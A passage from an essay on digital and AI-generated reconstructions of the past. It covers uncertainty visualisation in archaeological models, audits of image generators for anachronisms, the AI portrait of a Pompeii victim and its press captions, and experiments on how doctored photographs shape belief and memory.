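Tentoma, Georgopoulos and Vandesande's *Implementing VR Techniques for identifying the Authenticity Levels of a Monument* shows what following the codes involves for one building. The Library of Pantainos was a Roman library in the Agora, the civic centre of ancient Athens. Its remains are mostly foundations, partly preserved walls and a few column bases, and later builders carried off or reused other pieces. The team wanted to show the main hall, which held the scrolls, and the adjoining courtyard as they might have looked in 100 AD.

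They first recorded the ruins. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed about 3,350 square metres with laser scanners, a drone and conventional measuring instruments, and combined the results in a 3D model of what is there now. They then collected drawings and reports from the American School of Classical Studies at Athens, which excavated the library, along with publications about other Roman libraries of the period, and tracked these documents in a "Table of Sources". They formed a hypothesis about the missing parts only after that, and modelled it using basic shapes without architectural detail.

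The team made two versions of the reconstruction. In one, the surfaces suggest the original materials, and only objects that appear in photographs have photorealistic textures. In the other, colours show what kind of evidence supports each part. The colour scale has four categories: remains still in place, archaeological reports, analogy with similar buildings, and estimation. These divide into eight levels, with darker tones for greater accuracy. A supplementary scale covers parts based on several kinds of source. A user can walk through the hall on an ordinary computer and switch between the two versions, with the model of the actual ruins underneath.

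A viewer can thus see at once that a column is based on, say, an analogy with another library, but would need a link to the source to find out which one. Tentoma and colleagues list pop-up windows for that purpose as future work, along with alternative versions of the building and review by a team from more disciplines. Their work was careful and covered only part of one library, but it still did not do everything the codes recommend.

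Paradata takes particular effort to record because people make so many decisions while modelling. *Methods for Generating and Documenting Paradata* distinguishes methods people use before the work begins, such as metadata standards and registered plans, from those they use during it. Plans cannot cover unforeseen decisions, and keeping notes breaks the modeller's concentration. Denard concedes that modellers make many choices on "instinct", a feeling for what looks right that comes from long experience, and that recording them all is neither possible nor appropriate.

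Denard's answer is to match the amount of documentation to the reconstruction. A rough model that only shows a building's approximate size may need just a short note. A detailed reconstruction based on precise measurements and many comparable buildings needs a meticulous record, because other scholars will want to check the argument. This works as long as rough models look rough. A photorealistic picture with almost no evidence behind it would also need only a short note under this rule, because there is little to record, but its viewers need warning the most.

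An image generator could easily log the prompt, the captured view, the model version and the time. The log would help someone trace the file, but it wouldn't be paradata, because it wouldn't give reasons for what the image shows.

### Putting doubt into the picture

Most museum visitors will never open a table of sources, and a screenshot of the reconstruction won't include it. Archaeologists and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to show uncertainty in the image itself.

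One method is to make a reconstruction look like a drawing, with its edges drawn as strokes instead of its surfaces covered in realistic stone and plaster. Strothotte, Masuch and Isenberg proposed this in 1999, and *Digital 3D reconstruction as a research environment in art and architecture history* (Cazzaro, 2025) lists them among those who vary the curvature, sharpness or detail of lines. The software can, for example, use firm lines for an excavated wall and faint or loose lines for an inferred one.

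Cohen and Meskin think people trust pictures according to their type. If so, viewers may see a sketch as somebody's idea rather than a record. But bird-watchers rely on the drawings in field guides, and museum visitors could trust a neat ink drawing on the wall just as much.

Unger and colleagues combined drawing with transparency in nine short videos for the National Museum in Prague, made between 2020 and 2025. The sites range from a camp of Ice Age hunters to early Slavic settlements. Visitors watch standing up, on small screens and without sound, so the team could not rely on narration. They rendered the buildings in grey, like clay models, with slightly emphasised outlines. Structures that archaeologists had found are solid, hypothetical ones are semi-transparent, and people and movable objects are more transparent still. This neatly avoids the conflict in the Seville Principles, because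 the videos can show inhabitants whom viewers are unlikely to mistake for finds. The team used photorealism only for real objects and places whose shape and material they had captured by scanning or photography.

Eiteljorg had suggested something similar for photorealistic models. *Attractive Images or Good Information?*, the part of the article on remedies, shows the entrance to the Acropolis in Athens with the restored portions lightened, and in one version also outlined in white. Restorers of physical buildings already marked their additions this way. At Pompeii, they set tiles into walls to show where the ancient masonry ends. But Eiteljorg noticed that two categories, surviving and restored, were not enough. One flight of steps at the Acropolis is missing its middle, but both ends survive, so the shape of the middle is practically certain. Painting it the same colour as a conjectural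 roof would make it look far more doubtful than it is.

Colour scales allow for more categories. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Hypothetical 3D Reconstruction* (Foschi, Fallavollita and Apollonio, 2024) uses seven levels, each with its own colour and range of uncertainty percentages. To assign a level to part of a building, a modeller considers whether sources for it are available, who made them, their type and quality, and whether they contain enough detail. Level 2, for instance, is blue, covers 14 to 28 percent uncertainty and applies to a "reliable conjecture" based mainly on clear and accurate primary sources. A flowchart of yes-or-no questions helps different people choose the same level.

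Reconstructions use different colour keys to show certainty, so viewers need the key to read each one correctly. The evidence scale that Tentoma and colleagues adapted originally used warm colours for high certainty and cool colours for low certainty. A model by Foschi and colleagues shows reliable walls in blue, which a visitor used to the original scale would misread as uncertain. Cazzaro finds that scholars do not even agree on what to call the quality being measured, with some using "uncertainty" and others "plausibility", "reliability" or "probability".

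Foschi and colleagues consider several models of the same building the simplest and most effective way to put a hypothesis in context, though making them takes a lot of work. Colouring a roof purple shows visitors that scholars are unsure about it, but placing a flat roof next to a pitched one lets them see what the disagreement is about. Visitors may wrongly conclude that one of the two must be right, but they are less likely to think that archaeologists know what the roof looked like.

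Some of these methods survive copying better than others. Grey shading and transparency are part of the image itself, so they remain in a screenshot. A colour scale remains too, but someone may crop out its key. Anyone can also crop a pair of alternatives to show only one. A screenshot loses the switch between versions of the Library of Pantainos, just as it loses Google Earth's before-and-after button.

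### One figure for a whole building

A coloured model shows which parts are doubtful, but it does not let anyone compare two reconstructions at a glance. Foschi and colleagues therefore calculate an average uncertainty weighted by volume:

AU_V = Σ(Vol_i × Uncert_i) / Σ Vol_i

Here Vol_i is the volume of one architectural element, such as a wall or a column, and Uncert_i is its uncertainty. Empty space inside rooms does not count. Suppose a temple has a podium of 600 m³ at 10 percent uncertainty, walls of 300 m³ at 40 percent and a roof of 100 m³ at 90 percent. Multiplying each volume by its uncertainty and adding the results gives 60 + 120 + 90 = 270. Dividing that by the total volume of 1,000 m³ gives 27 percent for the whole temple.

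Weighting by volume keeps the average from depending on how a modeller divides the building. If one modeller treats the temple's roof as a single object and another builds the same roof from ten equal pieces, a plain average of the parts rises from 47 to 79 percent because the roof is counted ten times, while the volume-weighted average stays at 27 percent.

Multiplying probabilities works even less well. Foschi and colleagues cite an example by Niccolucci and Hermon, in which a model has ten elements and each is 80 percent likely to be right. If the elements are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, and it falls with every element that somebody adds. The calculation answers a real question, whether the whole model is exactly correct, but the answer is nearly always "almost certainly not", even for excellent work. Niccolucci and Hermon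 preferred to give the whole model the reliability of its least reliable element. That ignores everything else in the building. Applied to the temple, with all results expressed as uncertainty, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Roof as one element | Roof as ten elements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 47% | 79% |
| Multiplied reliabilities | 95% | almost 100% |
| Least reliable element | 90% | 90% |
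| Weighted by volume | 27% | 27% |

The weighted figure is the most useful of the four for comparing models, but it hides differences between parts of a building. The temple's 27 percent falls within level 2, the reliable conjectures, on the scale of Foschi and colleagues, but no part of the temple is in that range. The podium is better supported, the walls are less well supported, and the roof is close to pure invention.

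Volume is also a poor guide to what people notice. Someone looking down on the temple in a satellite viewer sees mainly its roof, so nearly everything in view is 90 percent uncertain. Decoration barely changes the overall figure, because a cubic metre of entirely invented painted plaster would raise it only from 27 to 27.1 percent. The figure leaves out people in the courtyard because they are not architectural elements. A team can use the same scale to assess surface appearance separately, and probably should for a realistic picture.

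The percentages measure the quality of the sources, so 27 percent doesn't mean that the temple has a 27 percent chance of being wrong. The formula also treats each part of the building separately, even when a mistake in one part would make another wrong, as when the roof is based on a guess about the walls.

Modellers no longer have to do the arithmetic by hand, though a person still has to judge the sources. *An Integrated and Open-Access Plugin for Uncertainty Assessment* (Apollonio, Fallavollita and Foschi, 2025) describes software that combines the seven-colour scale with the formula. In *An Open Tool for the Geometric Proofing and Uncertainty Assessment*, Foschi, Apollonio and Fallavollita (2026) also automate checks of a model's geometry, which they tried on a complex building in the style of the architect Palladio.

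### What visitors understand

All these techniques rest on expectations about how people will read them. Unger and colleagues expect people to understand intuitively that a hand-drawn image is an interpretation. They also think stylised reconstructions often communicate better than photographs of an excavation. Cazzaro thinks films, games and site apps for a wide public need more photorealism to be appealing. Archaeologists' experience with audiences is some evidence for these expectations, but it can't show what visitors believe after seeing a reconstruction.

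Eiteljorg suspected in 2000 that finding out how to help viewers without overwhelming them would take psychological studies. The Seville text names visitor studies as the best way to evaluate displays for the general public. Tentoma and colleagues recommend questionnaires and interviews for the Library of Pantainos but have not yet run a visitor study, so they cannot yet know whether tourists understand their colours.

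The results of such a study would depend heavily on the questions. A museum could show some visitors the grey version of a prehistoric house and others a photorealistic one, then ask both groups whether they enjoyed it and felt they had learned something. The realistic version might well score higher. If the museum instead asked which parts of the house excavators had found, it could check the answers against the excavation plan. Semi-transparent walls would be effective if visitors who saw them gave more correct answers, but not if visitors took them for glass or concluded that archaeologists had made up the whole house.

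### Objections and replies

Cleland (2024), in *A Critical Appraisal of Virtual Reconstructions in Archaeology*, reports the view of Maurizio Forte and others that the London Charter was too utopian to put into practice. Tentoma and colleagues likewise find the international guidelines broad and lacking in strict rules. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since under the London Charter's *Principle 1* each community should write its own detailed guidelines. Denard explains that the charter sticks to general principles so that they will outlast any particular technology. The Seville Principles were meant to supply the detail for archaeology, but they do not specify, for example, how transparent a doubtful wall should be.

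Opgenhaffen, Revello Lami and Mickleburgh (2021), in *Art, Creativity and Automation*, criticise both codes more broadly as too generic for today's complex digital work, not widely adopted and not updated for at least ten years. In their experience, the London Charter also restricts creative thinking. At a roundtable they organised in the Netherlands in February 2020, a quick survey asked participants which principles were still relevant. From the London Charter, participants chose sustainability, access and implementation. They did not choose documentation, which Denard calls "the beating heart" of the charter, although they did choose scientific transparency, among others, from the Seville Principles. Machine learning was one of the prominent answers when the organisers asked what the codes lacked. The survey covered only specialists at one meeting, so it is weak evidence about the field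 as a whole.

The criticism that the charters are out of date is partly right. The duty to publish sources still applies, but the London Charter defines paradata in terms of human interpretation, and an AI model can fill in a wall without anyone interpreting anything. Opgenhaffen and colleagues themselves offer a kinder explanation for the charters' low adoption. The case studies in the journal issue they edited record their methods carefully and treat transparency as important, but rarely mention the charters as the reason. Archaeologists may have absorbed the main idea so thoroughly that they stopped citing it, or it may always have been part of good scholarship.

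Denard argues that documentation gives modellers more creative freedom. A modeller who knows that a carved block belonged to a larger structure, but not where it went, can try several positions and publish even a wild one if they attach their reasoning. Beacham (2011), in *Concerning the Paradox of Paradata*, adds that written history has always mixed hard evidence with inspired imagination, and that historians can document the same mixture in a model. This answers the complaint about what the charter permits but doesn't fully answer the one about time, because a modeller who has to justify every experiment will probably try fewer of them.

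Another objection is that the codes make the past dull. Many people, especially children, cannot picture a room from a ground plan, and a lifelike courtyard may be the first thing at a site that makes sense to them. Tentoma and colleagues agree that a reconstruction should stir feelings and not be too academic. If scholars refuse to supply such pictures, the public may get them from people with fewer scruples. Cazzaro cites Karen Kensek's example of Troy, which most people now picture as it looked in the 2004 film. Archaeologists at the University of Cincinnati produced their own reconstruction around the same time, but it made much less impression.

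A reconstruction can be both realistic and honest to some extent. The Prague team used photorealism only for what they had scanned, and Eiteljorg would accept a realistic reconstruction if it came with information about which parts were real, preferably after viewers had seen the ruins. Denard wants film studios to publish documentaries that separate fact from invention, but acknowledges that nobody has made a concerted effort to make this happen. All of these solutions depend on the person who controls the display.

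The latest proposal is certification. In *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles*, Frischer and Bendicho (2025) plan a website where teams can voluntarily register projects and submit them to peer review through the journal *Studies in Digital Heritage*. Projects that meet the standards would receive a Seal of Compliance, to distinguish reconstructions based on sources from artistic or speculative ones. The seal would give museums and teachers a quick way to choose between two impressive models of the same temple. But as long as registration is voluntary, they could infer little from a missing seal, since a careful team may never have applied. People who come across a stray image of the model would see the seal only if the model's makers had put it in the image itself. The same is true of the disclosure labels that some laws now require for AI images.

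## AI pictures of the past checked against the evidence

A model can add a wall that no one had a reason to include, and the wall may still be accurate. One way to check a model's accuracy is to generate many pictures of a period and compare them with what specialists know about it. Researchers have begun to do this, and Neanderthals make a good test case because scholars have changed their minds about them so much. The first descriptions, in the 1860s, portrayed them as crude and ape-like, and museum dioramas still showed them hunched over in the early twentieth century. Archaeologists have steadily revised that view since the 1950s.

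### Neanderthals drawn by DALL-E 3

Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, tested DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. They collected 100 pictures from the prompt "image depicting a day in the life of a neandertal, digital art" and 100 more after adding "based on expert knowledge of neandertal behavior". DALL-E 3 rewrites a user's prompt before drawing, so they ran both prompts again with an instruction not to change the wording, for a total of 400 pictures. They also had GPT-3.5, the language model behind early versions of ChatGPT, write 200 one-paragraph descriptions of a Neanderthal's day.

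Magnani and Clindaniel compared the generated material with 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works that mention Neanderthals, published between 1923 and 2023. To compare pictures with text, they used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to turn either a picture or a passage into a list of 512 numbers. A picture of a mammoth and a sentence about mammoths get similar lists. For each year, they calculated the average distance between the generated material and that year's abstracts. They dated the material by averaging the 20 closest years.

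The GPT-3.5 texts were dated to the early 1960s and the pictures to the late 1980s and early 1990s. DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts were dated to the early 1970s, and the rewriting seems to have made the pictures slightly more old-fashioned. For the basic prompt, the pictures had an average date of 1987.4 when the prompt was used as typed and 1985.6 when it was rewritten.

These dates look more precise than they are. An average of 20 different years can't be later than 2013 or 2014, even if the closest years are the most recent ones. A picture that matched no period better than any other would be dated to around the middle of the range, perhaps the late 1970s, which is not far from the dates the pictures received. The result for the texts is therefore stronger evidence of dated content than the result for the pictures. Magnani and Clindaniel call the method exploratory.

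The pictures look worse when a person examines them. Magnani and Clindaniel selected the image closest to the average of each of the four sets. Most of the figures were stooped and hairy, with jaws and brows too exaggerated for any Neanderthal, and they resembled early twentieth-century drawings more than current research. Heavily muscled males stood in the foreground of all four images, and the only child appeared in response to an expert prompt. The technology was far too advanced, and included baskets, ladders, thatched roofs, glass vessels and metal implements. Asking for expert knowledge helped a little, since the rewritten expert prompts led to less body hair and more plausible faces.

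The date CLIP gives a picture depends on which subjects the picture shares with the abstracts, so an inaccurate jaw hardly affects it. A picture dated to 1987 can therefore show anatomy as it was understood in 1910 and include a glass jar.

### Headphones in the eighteenth century

*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) is a much larger audit of three models that anyone can download: Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, both from 2024. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]" and combined one of 100 everyday activities, such as farming or listening to music, with one of ten periods between the seventeenth century and the twenty-first. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 30,000.

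De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić first looked at style, using a classifier that correctly labeled about 89 percent of test images. No prompt asked for a style, but the models strongly favored certain ones. Stable Diffusion XL rendered 93 percent of its seventeenth-century scenes as engravings, while 88 percent of FLUX.1's looked like paintings. For the 1910s and the 1930s, between 73 and 82 percent of each model's pictures were monochrome. The researchers then prompted Stable Diffusion XL to make photorealistic pictures and avoid black and white. Engravings still made up 83 percent of its seventeenth-century pictures, and its 1930s pictures mostly switched from monochrome photographs to paintings.

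The models had learned what pictures from the 1930s look like rather than how the decade looked to people at the time. Most surviving photographs from the period are black and white.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also searched for anachronisms. For each prompt, a language model listed objects that might wrongly appear and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Three AI systems that can interpret images then answered the questions about each picture, and the majority answer counted. The systems found headphones in pictures of the eighteenth century, a vacuum cleaner in the nineteenth, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

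This method can check 30,000 pictures, more than any historian would agree to review. But it catches only mistakes covered by the questions a language model generates, so it will find a smartphone but probably miss a collar from forty years after the period shown. The audit of race and gender has a similar weakness, because it compares the pictures with a language model's estimate of who would plausibly have been there.

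### Why old pictures win

Both sets of results fit the way such models learn. A model learns how often things appear together in its training pictures, and it has no separate way of learning which pictures specialists have since rejected. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 training images captioned "Neanderthal" show a stooped, hairy man, because illustrators have been drawing him for over a century, and 200 follow recent research. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would draw the stooped man four times out of five. A new discovery changes what the model draws only once enough people have drawn it. The headphones probably have the same cause, since they are common in modern photographs of people listening to music.

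Magnani and Clindaniel suspect that copyright and paywalls add to the problem. They could download only 378 works on Neanderthals in full, most of them from 1927 or earlier. They attribute this partly to American copyright law, under which only works up to that year had become free to use. If developers' training data is similarly skewed, their models learn more from old scholarship than from new. OpenAI has not disclosed DALL-E 3's training data, so this is an inference from its output.

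Developers can also introduce errors while trying to fix others. In 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and critics said Google had overcorrected for the usual bias towards white faces.

The model renders every detail equally sharply, whatever its source. The Neanderthal's hide clothing has some support in the literature and the glass jar has none, but both appear in the same focus and firelight. An illustrator who is unsure about a hut can put it in shadow or leave it half sketched. A user can also ask a generator for a blurred hut, but only if they already know that the hut is doubtful.

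All the image models in the two audits date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models can search the web and would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as putting laptops in the 1930s, so the audits' error rates are not a reliable guide to them. They may still make subtler mistakes, which are harder for non-specialists to notice. The audits also don't measure whether the public believes the pictures, because they only compare the pictures with scholarship. A viewer might laugh at a glass jar in a Neanderthal camp or accept the whole scene, and the error count would be the same.

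### The man with the mortar

In principle, archaeologists can supply the knowledge a model lacks and discard its mistakes. The Archaeological Park of Pompeii tried this in April 2026 with an AI picture of a man who died in the eruption of 79 AD.

Amoretti, Bonetto and colleagues (2026) report in *Il rinvenimento di due vittime dell'eruzione fuori porta Stabia a Pompei* that excavators uncovering a tomb outside the Porta Stabia, one of Pompeii's southern gates, found the skeletons of two men. Both had apparently been heading for the coast. One died in a pyroclastic current, a fast-moving cloud of hot ash and gas. The other, who is the subject of the picture, had died about two hours earlier, during the fall of volcanic stones.

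He lay curled on his right side, with his right arm raised to support a large, fractured terracotta mortar, a bowl for grinding food. A lamp lay near his left hand, and he wore a plain iron ring on his left little finger. Ten bronze coins lay close together by his pelvis, presumably in a bag that had rotted away. No more than 20 centimetres of pumice covered him. Pumice fell at roughly 15 centimetres an hour and stopped at about six in the morning on the second day, so the excavators think he died between five and six. They think he was using the mortar to shield his head, and they cite Pliny the Younger, who wrote that people fleeing the same eruption tied pillows to their heads.

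Paolo Kirschner of the University of Padua's Digital Cultural Heritage Laboratory made the picture, supervised by the archaeologist Jacopo Bonetto and the park's director, Gabriel Zuchtriegel. Kirschner used ChatGPT Pro for the basic image and Photoshop to retouch it and insert the mortar. The surroundings and what the report calls "cinematic" details came from Nano Banana Pro, which belongs to the family of Google models that later generated images in Google Earth.

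Reuters' *Archaeologists use AI to generate image of Pompeii victim* (2026) describes the result as a man ducking for cover with a large bowl over his head and a flaming Vesuvius behind him. The park and the university also made a video. Bassi (2026), in *AI makes Pompeii victim's final moments look shockingly real*, describes him there as covered in soot, with a terrified look, running down the street of a ruined city. The evidence for these features varies a great deal:

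| Feature | Support in the excavation report |
|---|---|
| An adult man | Shape of the pelvis and skull |
| His age | About 35 from tooth wear, but roughly 24 to 32 from the pelvis |
| The mortar | The object itself, with the maker's stamp |
| Holding it over his head | The raised arm and the mortar's position, plus interpretation |
| His face and expression | None |
| The street | None; he died outside the gate, near the top of a deep layer of pumice |
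| The view of Vesuvius | The eruption is certain, but what he could see at that hour is not |

The face is the weakest part of the picture and the part people are most likely to remember. Forensic artists can estimate a face by modelling muscle and skin over a skull, but Amoretti and colleagues, who used the man's skull and teeth to judge his sex and age, don't describe doing this. They name the software but give neither the prompts nor a reason for each visible choice, so their report lacks some of the paradata that archaeologists' own charters call for. The street is also doubtful. The pumice there was up to 2.7 metres thick, so by the end he was probably walking on about two metres of it.

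Bonetto and Zuchtriegel acknowledged much of this, calling the picture an experiment that others could improve in many details. They found the process hard to control from start to finish, and wrote that the AI sometimes seemed to develop a dynamic of its own. They also warned that people working with it may unconsciously accept whatever it produces, even where that conflicts with what they know about the ancient world. This warning is serious because expert supervision is the main difference between their picture and one made by a non-expert.

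### What the captions told readers

Little of that caution reached the headlines. In the Associated Press story *Archaeologists at Pompeii use artificial intelligence to reveal face of one victim*, Zampano (2026) reported that the techniques were meant to translate "skeletal and archaeological data into a realistic human likeness". A reader could easily take this to mean that the face came from the skull. Another Associated Press version, *Archaeologists at Pompeii use AI to reconstruct the face* (2026), replaced "reveal" with "reconstruct", which is better but still leads readers to expect a face.

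In its caption, the agency wrote that an image released by the Italian Culture Ministry "shows a victim of the AD 79 eruption" and did not mention AI. CBS News' *Archaeologists at Pompeii use AI to reveal the face of a victim* carried that wording together with the label "Italy Pompeii AI Portrait". Deseret News (2026) also used the caption in a story about the portrait. The caption would be accurate under a photograph of the skeleton, which the ministry also released, and Bassi has a similar caption under such a photograph. Because the same words fit both a record image and a generated one, they can't help a reader tell the two apart.

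Other outlets did better with short labels and captions. Euronews (2026) captioned the picture as an "AI reconstruction", although it also called the image scientifically based in the article. Finestre sull'Arte's *Pompeii, artificial intelligence reconstructs for the first time the escape* labelled the generated pictures "Reconstruction with AI" and the photographs "Skeleton find". Smithsonian Magazine stated in its caption that researchers had used AI and photo editing. Its article wrongly put the man's ring on a toe, which anyone can correct from the excavation report, but the report can't be used to correct his face.

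### Whether archaeologists should make such pictures

In a statement published by Finestre sull'Arte, Zuchtriegel mainly argues that archaeologists must use AI tools themselves because otherwise people without the necessary training will. In the excavation report, Zuchtriegel and Bonetto add that specialists can look at a row of columns and imagine the roof and the garden, but most visitors cannot. Since the public pays for excavations, they think archaeologists owe it an account that six-year-olds could follow. AI makes reconstructions quickly and cheaply enough for small sites that could never afford a team of 3D modellers.

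The prediction about other people was right. Three months later Google was inviting teachers to generate a Roman town from a single sentence. But careful pictures won't necessarily replace careless ones. A film shaped the popular image of Troy far more than the archaeologists' own reconstruction did. The argument also supports making pictures but doesn't show that they need to look like photographs. The museum in Prague showed its prehistoric people as semi-transparent figures.

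Bonetto replies that the pictures are meant to stir emotion. In *AI e archeologia pubblica*, an article in the University of Padua's magazine Il Bo Live, Bonetto says that archaeologists wrongly spent decades addressing tourists and young people in academic language. The article distinguishes scientifically documented reconstruction, interpretive visualisation and evocative rendering. This distinction is useful, but the picture of the man with the mortar fits two of these categories because it shows a documented bowl above an evocative face.

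Marcello Mogetta, an archaeologist at the University of Missouri who had no part in the project, told Popular Science that it was a responsible use of AI. His reasons were that qualified archaeologists had based the "realistic (though not real!)" animation on their own findings and published it through official channels. Those are good reasons to trust the mortar, but they may also lead people to trust the face, which has no support beyond the same official source.

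Bonetto and Zuchtriegel acknowledge that some archaeologists dislike such images for looking like a video game or a comic, and suspect some professional snobbery. They also point out, fairly, that many hand-drawn reconstructions are questionable in their details. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer makes a more substantial criticism. He told the German broadcaster DW that when people pretend to have footage of an event, "you make something seem clear that is not actually clear". DW is probably right that most viewers understand that a video of ancient Rome is fake, but someone who knows that nobody filmed Pompeii can still believe that scientists worked out the man's face from his bones.

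Critics also worry that a vivid picture will persist despite evidence against it. The Neanderthal study gives this some support, since a generator released in 2023 still drew the stooped figure that scholars had been revising since the 1950s. The study shows that outdated images persist in what models produce, and that each new batch can add to the images later models learn from. It leaves open whether they remain equally well in people's minds.

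The Pompeii picture can be revised more quickly than an old painted diorama, and it may soon need revising. The excavators took soil samples from around the man's pelvis and hands to look for traces of leather and cloth, and the results could show that his clothes in the picture are wrong. Kirschner could then quickly generate a corrected version, but the park would still have to persuade every news site that ran the first one to replace it.

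## Experiments on what pictures make people believe and remember

Psychologists were studying the effects of misleading pictures long before AI could generate them. Most used ordinary or hand-altered photographs, and a few have now repeated the work with AI. The effects are fairly consistent, but often narrower than the term "implanted memories" suggests.

### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make a claim seem truer without being evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and asked them to judge a claim about each within about three seconds. Half the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work. The photograph of John Key, then prime minister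 of New Zealand, showed him at a podium near a flag, which gave no evidence of whether he was still alive.

The students answered "true" more readily when there was a photograph, mainly for names they barely knew. The photographs made them more likely to accept both the claim that a person was alive and the claim that a person was dead, so they weren't just treating a picture as evidence that someone was alive. Psychologists often express such shifts in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For the unfamiliar names, the shift was about 0.2 among 92 students in New Zealand and 0.5 among 48 in Canada.

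In another experiment, half of the 54 students read a few words describing the photograph, such as Key's sex, hair, occupation and podium, instead of seeing it. The words had a similar effect. Another 70 students judged trivia such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", sometimes next to a photograph of macadamia nuts. The photographs shifted judgments of difficult claims by about 0.4 standard deviations but had no clear effect on claims that most people can answer.

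Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) report several replications in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, and *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) extends the finding beyond the first few seconds. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, however, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information distorted people's answers as usual, but adding photographs did not make them say "true" more often.

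A genuine satellite view could have the same effect as the picture of macadamia nuts. An aerial picture of a town square, placed next to a claim about a massacre there, shows only that the square exists, but it may make the claim feel truer to someone who knows nothing about the town.

Generated pictures can give a claim more support because they can show the event itself, such as a massacre. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), a preregistered experiment, found that people believed false headlines more when the accompanying AI images were realistic or strongly supported the headline. This does not prove that the images caused all of the extra belief, since a headline that is easy to illustrate may also be easier to believe.

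### A balloon ride that never happened

In *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) tested whether a fake photograph could change what people remember of their own lives. For each of 20 students, they pasted childhood pictures of the student and family members into a photograph of a hot-air balloon. Relatives had confirmed that none of the students had ever ridden in one. In three interviews over one to two weeks, the students tried to remember the ride and three real childhood events, with a photograph of each in front of them. When a student remembered nothing, the interviewer asked them to close their eyes and picture the scene. The students also spent a few minutes each night trying to recall it.

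None of the students remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. Independent raters judged that by the end of the third interview, four students had a clear false memory and six had a partial one. One student who at first had "no memory whatsoever" later said that the ride had cost about $10 and taken place at a local school, and was fairly sure that their mother had taken the photograph from the ground.

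The 50 percent figure has become well known, but it comes from a sample of 20 and is compatible with a true rate from about 27 to 73 percent. No comparison group went through the same interviews without the fake photograph, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the imagining. Less than 30 percent of what the students reported was visible in the photograph. Students with a full or partial false memory were on average 44.5 percent confident that the ride had happened, compared with about 91 percent for real events they recalled.

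In *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Scandinavia, and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event. That supports the original rate but doesn't show that photographs are uniquely powerful. In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words*, Garry and Wade (2005) found that a short written story produced more false memories than a fake photograph. *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories* likewise found more false images and memories among people who read a description first than those who saw the photograph first.

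A genuine photograph can also support a false story. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which all participants heard about a fictional incident from their own childhood, and half also received a real photograph of their school class from that year. The rate of false memories was 23 percent without the photograph and 65 percent with it. A visitor who reads an invented story while looking at a real view of Pompeii is in a somewhat similar position, although they don't have to be persuaded that they were part of the story.

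How researchers identify false memories also matters. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* notes that an influential early experiment, in which people came to remember being lost in a shopping centre as children, used only outside judges to decide who remembered. A later replication also asked the participants. Wade and colleagues (2018) recommend reporting false beliefs separately from false memories, because someone can accept that an event happened without remembering it. People who look at a picture of ancient Rome never saw the ancient city, so they can only have beliefs about it, but they can have false memories of the ruins or the original photograph.

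### Protests with extra police

Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, studied memories of public events rather than private life. They altered a famous 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing, adding a large crowd on both sides. They also added police and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a photograph of a peaceful march in Rome. According to a study guide to the paper, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, 187 Italian students each saw one version of each photograph and then answered questions from memory.

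The added crowd raised students' estimates of attendance in Beijing but did not change how violent they thought the event was. The altered Rome picture had a broader effect. Of those who saw it, 67 percent said that people had been injured, compared with 34 percent of those who saw the original. In a second experiment, 112 adults aged 50 to 84 were less willing to join a similar demonstration after seeing the altered picture of the march.

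UC Irvine's announcement, *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), describes these results as changes in memory, but some may reflect ordinary reasoning. A student who barely remembers the march has only one picture to go on, and if it shows riot police, the student can sensibly conclude that people got hurt.

In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash tested this by making some of the fakes obvious. Across three experiments, 594 British adults saw a picture of the 2012 Olympic torch relay or the 2011 royal wedding. Some saw the genuine photograph, some saw a skilful fake with protesters and extra police, and some saw a fake that was either labelled with a disclaimer or badly made. In the badly made wedding picture, a police motorcycle had no front wheel.

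When the experiments were combined, the skilful fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters by 0.70 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.90), and the obvious fakes raised them by 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70). These results are consistent with anything from no difference between the two kinds of fake to a moderately larger effect for the skilful ones. If people had reasoned only from evidence, the obvious fakes should have had little effect.

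These effects were real but limited. In the torch relay experiment, the skilful fake raised the median estimate from 5 protesters per 1,000 spectators to 35, so people still thought nearly everyone had come to cheer. Both kinds of fake also raised estimates of arrests. The fakes had no reliable effect on answers to seven of the ten questions Nash asked in more than one experiment, including those about support for the wedding and willingness to protest.

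### AI edits and false memories

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, carried out a similar test with AI. They gave 200 American adults two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including news pictures, travel views and documentary shots. After two minutes of playing Pac-Man, the participants saw a second set, with 50 people assigned to each of four versions:

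- the same photographs again
- five-second AI videos made from the original photographs
- photographs after the researchers had used Photoshop's AI to change 12 of the 24
- five-second AI videos made from that edited set

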